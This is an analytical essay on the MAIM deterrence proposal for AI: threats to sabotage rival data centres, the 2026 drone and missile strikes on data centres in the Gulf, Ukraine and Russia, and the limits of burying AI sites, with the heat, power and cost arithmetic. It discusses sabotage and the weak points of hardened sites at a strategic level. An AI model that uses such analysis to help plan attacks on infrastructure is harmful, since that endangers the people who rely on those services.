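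Even an attacker with the means to sabotage a data centre might be afraid to do so. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review, a statement of American nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to support MAIM, as evidence that a vague threat can deter, because rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a response. But if those warnings deter attacks on American infrastructure, they should also deter the sabotage of American data centres.

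Governments might also not consider acting at all. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model counts as normal business, while firing missiles at a data centre does not. To act, a government would have to reverse that judgement, be confident that AI was about to transform the balance of power, and convince its rival that it was not bluffing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

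The debate has moved somewhat in their direction. Stokes's CNAS report recommends that Washington rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI programme, including when and how to do it. But it recommends only an exercise, and CNAS is a think tank with no power to order an exercise or an attack. Chinese state media reacted angrily to talk of attacking data centres. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* likened such talk to terrorism and presented it as the latest stage of American efforts to contain Chinese technology. A state newspaper would probably have said this whatever Chinese planners thought in private. Still, the reaction suggests that Beijing might see an American threat to sabotage data centres as an attempt to keep China behind, even if Washington meant it as an offer of mutual restraint.

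RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their answer is persuasive only where the bid is clear, and a company that builds a larger data centre because its customers want more computing has not obviously threatened anyone.

Delaney, one of the proposal's best-known critics, has estimated the probability of each step in the sequence. Besides the 70 per cent for China's fear of disempowerment, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which is far from a dismissal. But the figures are personal judgements, and the multiplication treats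 the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight. A six-month delay would also fall short of lasting stability.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

The RAND paper argues that even a believable threat probably would not deter a government, because giving up its AI programme voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage. The government might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

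If achieving superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, and sabotage would leave it 10 worse off than if it had never tried, racing looks worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the loss from sabotage has to rise from 10 to more than 100 before the government would prefer to stop. To deter the government, an attacker must therefore be almost certain of success or threaten something much worse than the loss of computers.

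Abecassis doubts that saboteurs could be so certain. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to spread among different types of chips run by different organisations, and an operator could stop it by turning off the power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Attackers using missiles and drones have a similar problem hitting enough targets.

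Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. This slowed both sides but stopped neither. He had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development in such a game, though he admits that the sample is small. Game designers also decide how well sabotage works, so the results are better evidence of informed expectations than of how well real data centres would withstand attack.

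If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would make MAIM considerably more dangerous. Abecassis does allow that risk-averse leaders might abandon a project with a high chance of failing, even when the potential gains seemed to justify the risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower standard for success. They hope that MAIM will delay destabilising projects for some years, until governments can verify one another's behaviour. It could also help against a state that insists on racing, by making the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, more likely to provoke sabotage than safer ones. Delaney suggests that limited damage could also matter if China inserted hidden flaws into American models, or claimed to have done so, and the United States became unwilling to trust them with military work.

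These replies show that imperfect sabotage can have some effect, but not that it would deter a government that thought it was close to winning. Such a government would weigh a possible delay against a permanent advantage.

### Where to draw the line

A deterrent threat has to be tied to a specific action. Abecassis wants a red line that a state must cross to do the forbidden thing, that others can monitor, and that a government can explain clearly. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research by a fleet of thousands of AI systems. He expects this recursive process to take months, during which others could see and disrupt it.

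Abecassis thinks this line comes very late. If progress were faster, rivals might not recognise what was happening until it was over. There may also be no clear moment when the line is crossed, because AI will speed up its developers' work gradually. A government could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Drawing the line earlier raises other problems. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A model built to write better software may also be better at AI research, even if no one intended that. Foreign spies would have to judge all this at a distance. Inspections might help them, but Abecassis finds the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage circular, because the threat is convincing only if a state can detect violations, and it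 needs the inspections to detect them.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line, since people obey laws that use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Governments could begin with a rough understanding and refine it through talks, relying on espionage until they agreed on inspections. If they still misunderstood each other, one government could use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other had gone too far.

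Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM does not depend on attribution. Small acts of sabotage do slow a project whoever caused them, but they work poorly as warnings if the target does not know who was responsible. An engineer who finds a ruined training run may suspect a software fault, a criminal or the wrong country. To send a warning, the saboteur has to reveal itself, at least privately, and risk retaliation.

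Abecassis would set the line earlier, at things that are easier to monitor, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing. This would delay some of AI's benefits and forbid work that governments now encourage. It also brings him closer to MAIM than to its critics at RAND. He objects to how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use exposed computing as a restraint, but his alternative requires computing to be even more visible.

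### Dangers that come with any race

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that two governments watching each other for an undefined moment of danger would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each would scrutinise the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

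Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these are all objections to a race for superintelligence, whatever doctrine the racers follow. If every government renounced MAIM, their spies would still misjudge foreign laboratories, a sudden breakthrough could still cause panic, and somebody might still lose control of an AI system. A frightened government could still order an attack, perhaps with less warning than MAIM's escalation ladder would give.

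Without MAIM, other dangers would shrink or disappear. Governments would no longer be threatening to attack under conditions that neither side could define, and they would have no reason to leave valuable computers exposed on purpose. The disputes about MAIM itself are therefore whether its threats are credible, whether sabotage can do more than delay a rival, whether red lines can work, and whether deliberate exposure is wise. The hair-trigger balance comes partly from the race, which creates fear and bad intelligence, and partly from MAIM, because a standing threat of sabotage gives each side another reason to interpret an ambiguous event as the start of an attack.

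### The rival that fortifies anyway

Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States could refuse to take part in MAIM. It could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and make their progress difficult for an enemy to understand. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm understandings about red lines and escalation. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible, which would alarm a rival most.

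Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even then. Hardening would consume resources that the racing state could have spent on research. And if the state had already ignored demands for transparency, negotiations and milder interventions, fortifying would confirm that its intentions were belligerent. Other governments could then justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

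The inference is reasonable when those earlier warnings have occurred and the fortification far exceeds what an ordinary business would need. Otherwise, it is much weaker. A government might harden its data centres because it wants dominance, because it fears that a rival does, or because MAIM's supporters have threatened to sabotage them. After the Iranian drone attacks of March 2026, a company might also reinforce a data centre in the Gulf for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

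## What attacks on data centres did in 2026 and how states responded

Before 2026 there was almost no wartime evidence about how data centres fare under attack. That year, Iran attacked sites in the Gulf between March and July, Russia attacked sites in Ukraine from September, and Ukraine attacked sites in Russia in October. Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud services, and the attackers mostly used drones. No American or Chinese company trains its most advanced models at any of these sites, so the attacks are better evidence of how buildings and networks fail than of how a great power would react to losing a site where it does train them.

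### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, 404 Media reported that "objects" had hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates, causing "sparks and fire", and that about 60 Amazon cloud services were failing in the region. A day later Amazon said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE. The company reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

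Accounts differ on whether the third site, in Bahrain, was hit directly. Amazon said a drone struck nearby and damaged it, while Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, count it among the sites Iran hit. Amazon's account is probably right, because it is more specific and Amazon had to assess the building. According to Delo's Slovenian report *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site at all.

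The strikes disrupted banks, payment platforms and ride-hailing apps, partly because they hit more than one place. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Fires and power cuts usually affect one zone at a time, so a customer who keeps copies in several zones can normally carry on, but an attacker can hit several at once. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026) reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and that Amazon had designed the system to survive the loss of one.

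At the end of March Iran declared 18 American technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle, Boeing and Tesla. The next day it struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain and started a fire. According to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it was attacking data centres that supported the enemy's military and intelligence operations.

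At about the same time, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Vogt and Kollars mention it without describing the weapon or the damage. They think Iran hit data centres to punish American companies and the local organisations that used their servers, and to threaten more attacks if its demands were not met.

In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI cluster under construction for which OpenAI is a partner. A Reuters report of 11 September, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, describes a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The map placed the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops outside Abu Dhabi. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

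### Missiles in July and permanent losses

Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported the claim as unverified. Iranian state media presented the strike as retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The Guards also cited Amazon's support for American military operations.

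Bloomberg then compared the pictures Iran had released with coarser ones from a European satellite and found damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that an analyst confirmed the damage but could not tell how extensive it was. The American government had asked two satellite companies to limit the release of their sharper images of the region. Iran's claim to have destroyed the sites therefore remains unproven. The missiles caused no new regional outage, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, when it lost a second zone.

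On 15 September Amazon announced that data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones, was permanently lost. It was still working on the other two UAE zones more than six months after the first strikes, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Amazon's wording covers a whole region and a zone, either of which may contain several buildings, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes a loss of data at two facilities.

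Most customers lost little permanently because they had time to move their work to other regions. Amazon advised this after the first Bahrain zone failed in March, and most customers moved before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same day, more customers would have had to rely on whatever backups they already kept elsewhere.

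The permanent loss in the UAE is better evidence of what drones can do than the one in Bahrain. The zone lost in the UAE was the one that caught fire on 1 March. Amazon made its final assessment of Bahrain after the drone damage in March, the April attack and the July missiles, and the public record does not show which of them did the lasting harm.

The losses also differ from those an AI developer would suffer. A developer can copy a finished model to another site, as a bank can copy its records, but it would have to replace any destroyed chips, so the hardware would probably be the greater loss at a large training site.

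### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres

Russian forces struck several data centres in Kyiv in September. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, lists the reasons given by Russia's defence ministry. According to the ministry, the De Novo site processed military intelligence, New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, United DC carried the security services' international communications, and sites belonging to Vodafone and Omega Telecom gave the army fast internet access. These are one combatant's claims about its own targets, and none mentions AI.

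On 23 September drones twice struck Kyiv's Parkovy exhibition centre, which contained a data centre. The data centre's operators announced a complete shutdown on 1 October because of critical damage to equipment, according to EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*. A few days after the Parkovy attack, a strike on the telecoms operator Cosmonova cut the signal of some Ukrainian television channels.

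A Russian attack on 23 September also destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. This is the clearest case of preparation limiting the effects of an attack, although web hosting is much easier to move than a large training run.

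Ukraine's most damaging response was against Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Ukrainian drones halted work at a data centre in Sasovo on 8 October, disabled part of another in Kaluga on 9 October and shut down a third in Vladimir on 11 October. The Sasovo site stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish which of the two Ukraine had aimed at. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy clarified after that strike that Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

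Within four days Yandex had lost all or part of three of its five data centres. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports problems with more than 80 cloud services, including the interface other companies use to access Yandex's language model. A pizza chain and an airport were among the customers that had trouble with their websites. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a person familiar with Yandex's systems who spoke to The Bell, a Russian news outlet. The person said the company could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. As in the UAE, the spare capacity might have been enough for one accident but not for a series of attacks.

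Rebuilding the Yandex sites could take up to six months if there are no further attacks, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026).

The strikes' reported effect on automated social media accounts is also doubtful. Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced the accounts' activity, and *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) reported a collapse, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this. Even a real fall in traffic during such a wide outage would not prove that the accounts ran on Yandex's servers, because their operators might have lost their own connections.

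On 14 October drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the city of Balakovo. The regional governor said the attack on the city killed one person. Sberbank confirmed the strike and said its services were running normally, but users reported problems with several of them, including its AI service GigaChat. Other companies' platforms were also failing that day, so the strike may not have caused the problems. It is also unclear how much work the site was doing, because it was still under construction but Ukrainian analysts say its first phase was already operating.

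By the end of October, Ukrainian drones had hit sites in six Russian regions, including facilities associated with the internet company VK and the Federal Tax Service, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Russia also continued its attacks, striking a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with drones on 2 December. The defence ministry said the centre helped Ukraine's forces process intelligence and satellite images. CNews could not establish how badly the strike damaged the site.

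### How much AI computing the attacks reached

The Yandex strikes came closest to being an attack on a country's AI programme. Yandex had three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, and used them mainly to train neural networks. Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, said all three had become unavailable, though they may only have lost power. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the strikes damaged any hardware for training AI, according to Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026), a Greek account of Reuters' reporting.

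If Yandex has lost the chips, it will struggle to replace them. They are Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, and sanctions make even those difficult to buy. *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia* (Teodoreanu, 2026) quotes a Russian IT expert who says that such equipment is expensive and reaches Russia by indirect routes, from sellers who are no longer deterred by sanctions. A rich American company could order new chips openly, though it would still have to wait for them. The same physical damage might therefore set Russia back for longer.

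The effect on international competition would be small in any case. Sberbank estimates that Russia is up to nine months behind the leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years. Sberbank has a reason to prefer the smaller figure because it sells its own AI models.

The Russian sites were also small by current standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts Kaluga's capacity at 63 megawatts, and UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"* puts Balakovo's planned capacity at up to 82. The shared Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more than 12 times Balakovo's planned capacity. According to EMPR, Balakovo's racks were to draw 12 to 15 kilowatts each, much closer to ordinary cloud equipment than to a modern AI rack. Most of the building was probably meant for banking and government services, although Russian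 state media had said that the site would house the country's largest supercomputer.

Reuters wrote that the October strikes appeared to be aimed at Moscow's attempt to develop competitive AI, while Zelenskyy spoke of responding in kind. Ukraine may have had both purposes. No government said in 2026 that it was bombing a data centre to stop a rival from reaching AGI, so the attacks do not test either Mutual Assured AI Malfunction or the RAND researchers' case for protection.

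These attacks give some evidence about whether punishment deters. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres and Ukraine replied in kind, but retaliation did not end the exchange, and Russia struck Dnipro seven weeks after the attack on Balakovo. This fits Mueller's view that punishment has to reach beyond the AI sector to deter attacks on that sector. However, two countries already fighting a major war have little further punishment left to threaten. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would have much more to lose from a first exchange.

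The attacks are even weaker evidence about hardening. An expert cited by UA.News said Yandex built its data centres in peacetime without allowing for such threats. Some commentators suggested Sberbank suffered less because it guarded its sites better, but losing an unfinished building would have disrupted few services anyway. A fair test would compare a protected site with an exposed one under similar attacks, and nobody has reported such a pair.

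### Protective plans in the UAE and Russia

The UAE began reviewing its plans for AI infrastructure soon after the Iranian attacks started. It had intended to build a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising the plan, and four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase, Stargate UAE, should go ahead on its existing site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

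Officials are considering putting some of the later data centres underground, although a bunker developer says this doubles construction costs (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. The builders are also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling.

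All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned, but also that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience, so its reply does not really contradict the report.

Dispersal could help the UAE even if Iran has no particular interest in AI. Stargate UAE is near an air base that came under attack during the war, and a missile that misses the base could hit the data centre. Later sites could be further from such targets. The UAE also has an obvious reason other than dominance to fortify its data centres, since Iran has struck some of them and published a map of Stargate UAE.

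Russia's digital development ministry sent recommendations to the relevant organisations after the October strikes. The document seems to date from 21 October, a week after the attack on Balakovo. It proposes nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground data centres, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026), a Norwegian-language article that draws on the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The ministry also proposes shielding servers, power supplies and cooling equipment from blast waves. It sorts data centres into three classes, K1 for strategic sites, K2 for economically important ones and K3 for corporate ones. The measures for each class are not public, but operators of K1 sites will probably have to do the most.

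An investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW told Kommersant that such protection adds 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a site, while a successful attack can destroy 87 per cent of its value and stop work for months. If a site's value equals its cost, protection that costs 10 per cent pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by about 11.5 percentage points over the life of the site, and protection that costs 5 per cent does so at about 6 points. This may be easy to justify for a Russian data centre within range of Ukrainian drones, but would be harder to justify for one in Siberia. Neither calculation shows that nets and jammers would work well enough to achieve these reductions.

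Private operators in other countries could not simply copy the Russian list. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, and that some newer drones send no radio control signals to jam. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment without permission.

President Vladimir Putin has also ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for Russian information services. TechRadar reports that operators have 10 days to make the capacity available and may keep using it, but must hand it over within 24 hours if a government subcommission asks for it. Kommersant estimates that customers already use nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud resources. The reserve could therefore take up roughly all the spare capacity and leave private companies with little to fall back on after an attack,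 which may be one reason some are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

### Insurance and investment

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insuring data centres in the Gulf is becoming more expensive, and expects the region to remain risky after the war. Companies have shared uninsured losses with customers in different ways. Amazon suspended billing in the affected regions and had given customers $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to Centrum.cz. Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that frees it from liability for drone attacks. The company said that the law already provided for such terms and that many of its services had used them before. Being able to refuse liability gives operators less reason to pay for physical protection and their customers more reason to pay for backups.

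Some investors left or waited. Pure Data Centre Group, a London company, paused all its investment in the Middle East after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites. *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) quotes its chief executive telling CNBC, "No one's going to run into a burning building." OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The delay may have other causes, since the companies announced the project nearly a year before the war.

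Others carried on, and the UAE said in May that it had received its first shipments of advanced Nvidia chips. In September, an adviser to data centre operators said that local investors were undeterred and that international ones were split between going ahead and waiting, according to The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026). An analysis from the Middle East Institute argues that Iran tried and failed to frighten investors, noting that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing. However, announced plans are a poor measure of confidence, because a government can keep a target for years while private investors delay funding.

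Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the institute, told The National (2026) in June that Ukraine had doubled its data centre capacity while under massive attack, and that he expected Gulf states to respond to Iran with ideas such as underground sites. Russia struck Kyiv's data centres three months later, so Ukraine's earlier growth shows that a country can build data centres during a war, but not that it can keep doing so when its enemy targets them.

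## How far burial and fortification can protect a large AI site

Officials in the UAE and Russia want to put some data centres underground. With enough rock overhead, a hall of chips can survive almost any conventional weapon. But the hall also needs electricity, cooling, a data connection and an entrance, all of which reach the surface. An attack on any of these could therefore stop the site working without harming the chips.

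### What rock and concrete stop

Rock, soil and concrete absorb blast, stop fragments and slow any weapon that burrows through them. How much an owner needs depends on the attacker.

Small drones carry little explosive, so light defences can prevent much of the damage. A net or screen can make a drone explode before it reaches the building, and reinforced walls stop most of the fragments. Nets suit data centres because they let air reach the cooling fans underneath. A solid roof would protect the fans better but would block their airflow.

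A cruise missile typically carries hundreds of kilograms of explosive, so a data hall needs thick reinforced concrete or several metres of earth above it to withstand a strike. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing in June 2025 of Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with fairly shallow underground halls. Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) reports that the bombs dropped on the main underground hall did not appear to pierce it. Israel also bombed the plant's power supply, and Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the power cut had badly harmed the underground halls, according to Dnevni avaz's Bosnian report *Ne znaju se razmjeri štete u Fordou, ali su jasni tragovi udara*.

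A sudden loss of power would probably do less damage to a data centre than to a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment centrifuges spin so fast that a power cut can wreck them, whereas a chip usually just stops. The data centre's owner would lose computing time but keep most of the hardware.

The United States then hit Natanz with two GBU-57s, 30,000-pound bombs that burrow into the ground before exploding. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies Iran's nuclear sites, expected them to have severely damaged the halls. The bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*), though its performance in different kinds of rock is secret. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute thought an attacker would probably need repeated hits to reach anything deeper.

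Few countries have such weapons. Israel had nothing that could reach Fordow, a deeper Iranian plant, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. But a depth that is safe today may not stay safe. JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract for prototype work on a successor that should reach deeper targets. Anyone who builds a buried site now has to guess what bombs will be able to do while the site is in use.

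A site under 100 metres of granite is not safe from nuclear weapons. Croucher cites a 2005 US National Research Council study, which found that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding just below the surface could severely damage granite tunnels about 150 metres down. Commercial bunkers are shallower. In *Corporations dig deeper*, Jones (2025) describes a design 200 feet (61 metres) underground with concrete walls nine feet thick. A physicist told her that it would probably survive a warhead landing more than about 1,000 feet (300 metres) away but be damaged by a closer one. Even a distant nuclear explosion could cut off the bunker's electricity and cooling, leaving the chips and data intact but unusable.

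### Heat, power and access

Heat is the main obstacle to burying a large site. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, a blog post in favour of underground sites, suggests that the steady temperature below ground could offset the cooling needs of AI chips. This is reasonable for a small bunker. A cubic metre of rock absorbs about 2.2 megajoules as it warms by one degree Celsius, so a one-megawatt bunker takes about 25 days to produce enough heat to warm a cube of rock 100 metres on each side by one degree.

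A one-gigawatt AI site produces enough heat in about 37 minutes to warm a cube of rock 100 metres on a side by one degree Celsius. If a buried site could release its heat only into that rock, the cube would be 39 degrees hotter after a day, and the chips would soon have nothing cool enough to carry their heat away. A bigger mountain would hardly help, because heat spreads only about five or ten metres through rock in a year, so the rock around the halls would become very hot while most of the mountain was still cool.

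The heat therefore has to leave the mountain. Removing it by evaporation would take about 36,000 cubic metres of water a day, and the vapour would need a way out. Air cooling would avoid the need for water, but if the air warmed by 20 degrees on its way through, the site would need about 42,000 cubic metres of it every second. At 10 metres per second, that flow would require intake tunnels with a combined cross-section of about 4,200 square metres, more than half a football pitch, and exhaust tunnels of the same size, which would defeat the purpose of building inside a mountain.

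Pipes are much more compact. If the water warms by 10 degrees, a flow of about 24 cubic metres per second can carry away a gigawatt of heat. That flow fits through a pipe roughly three metres wide, with another for the return. The water still has to be cooled, normally by a field of fans or towers in the open air, which an attacker could bomb instead of the mountain.

An owner near the sea or a deep lake could release the heat through submerged pipes, which are harder to hit than fans, but few places combine suitable rock, plenty of cold water and a gigawatt of spare electricity. The owner could also store cold water underground. A million cubic metres, warming by 20 degrees, would absorb the site's heat for about 23 hours. This could cover a brief interruption but not months of repairs, and the owner would have to excavate another enormous cavern.

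The power supply is similarly hard to protect. The last stretch of cable can run through a tunnel, but the grid beyond it is mostly pylons and substations. Generators inside the mountain would need fuel, air and an exhaust. CircleID proposes small nuclear reactors, which rarely need refuelling. But a reactor typically gives off about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, so putting one inside the mountain would roughly triple the heat that has to come out.

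Fibre-optic cables are the easiest connection to protect, since they are thin and can follow several routes. Entrances are harder to protect because they must admit staff and the replacement chips that owners install every few years. Croucher cites the view of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that monitors nuclear programmes, that the need for power, air, people and deliveries is a weakness of any underground plant.

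An owner could instead bury only the servers and networking equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the investment. At 100 kilowatts and half a square metre per rack, a gigawatt of racks would occupy about 5,000 square metres of floor, not counting aisles and supporting equipment, so a fairly compact bunker could protect them.

Burying the computers would frustrate an attacker who wanted to destroy a rival's computing permanently, but it would do much less against one who wanted to delay a training run by six months, because the transformers and fans would still be outside.

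### Underground data centres that already exist

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that most underground data centres occupy old caves, mines and military shelters. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one called Pionen in a 1943 civil defence shelter about 100 feet below Stockholm, and is converting a wartime bunker in Gothenburg into another. Homeland Security News Wire's *Underground Data Fortresses* describes a former Royal Air Force radar command centre in south-east England, also about 100 feet down, that the security firm Cyberfort now uses. The American military instead dug its own site, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers and communications there have operated since 1967 and were meant to survive a nuclear first strike.

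One of the largest commercial underground data centres is in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet of data centre space in a former limestone mine. That is slightly more than the 100,000 to 300,000 square feet Fortune (2026) gives for a typical data centre before the AI boom. The IEA says a traditional data centre usually needs 10 to 25 megawatts, so Boyers probably needs no more than a few per cent of a gigawatt, if it is typical for its size. The mine stays at 12 to 13°C all year, and its cool rock and air help to cool a data centre of that scale.

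These sites show that computers can run underground for years and that customers will pay for it. They are poor evidence about AI data centres, which can cover millions of square feet. An old mine might offer enough floor space, but it would still need a gigawatt of power and a way to remove as much heat.

### Cost and construction time

MAIM's proponents, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, say that burying AI data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Larry Hall, the bunker developer who says that going underground doubles construction costs, gave Jones much lower figures. He expected underground construction to cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States and take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface.

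If a surface site takes 1.5 to 3 years, the MAIM estimate implies 4.5 to 15 years. Size may explain part of the gap. Most of Hall's customers want something smaller than a Manhattan city block. He suggested that a concrete shelter as big as a block would cost about $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. His lowest quote was $45 million for an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet.

A gigawatt of computing costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's figures, of which about $12 billion is for everything except servers and networking. If burial doubled that $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third, to $50 billion. Even a fivefold increase would add $48 billion. "Hundreds of billions" therefore looks too high for a one-gigawatt site but plausible for a national programme, since doubling the same costs for 10 gigawatts would add $120 billion.

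Both estimates come from people with an interest in the answer, and neither Hall nor MAIM's proponents have built a gigawatt site underground. Hall sells bunkers, so he benefits if they sound affordable. MAIM depends on data centres staying exposed to attack, so its proponents have an incentive to conclude that burying them is impractical.

The delay from building underground could matter more than the cost. A company in a race may not accept even two extra years, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is probably right that this discourages burial. Replacing a surface site may also be quicker than digging a bunker. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* modelled a single attack that destroyed 90 per cent of a country's AI computing, and found that it caused little delay because so much new computing comes into service each year. Delays were longer when the attacker also hit chip factories or destroyed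 new data centres as they opened. Burial would be most useful against repeated attacks on new sites, because exposed replacements could be destroyed too.

The model assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate despite the attacks, although real investors might refuse to fund more sites that could be attacked. The same article predicts that an attacked state would move its leading projects into dispersed, hardened sites. An attack meant to keep AI vulnerable to future strikes could therefore persuade the victim to move it where strikes can't reach, if the victim had several years to build underground.

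### Fordow as a test case

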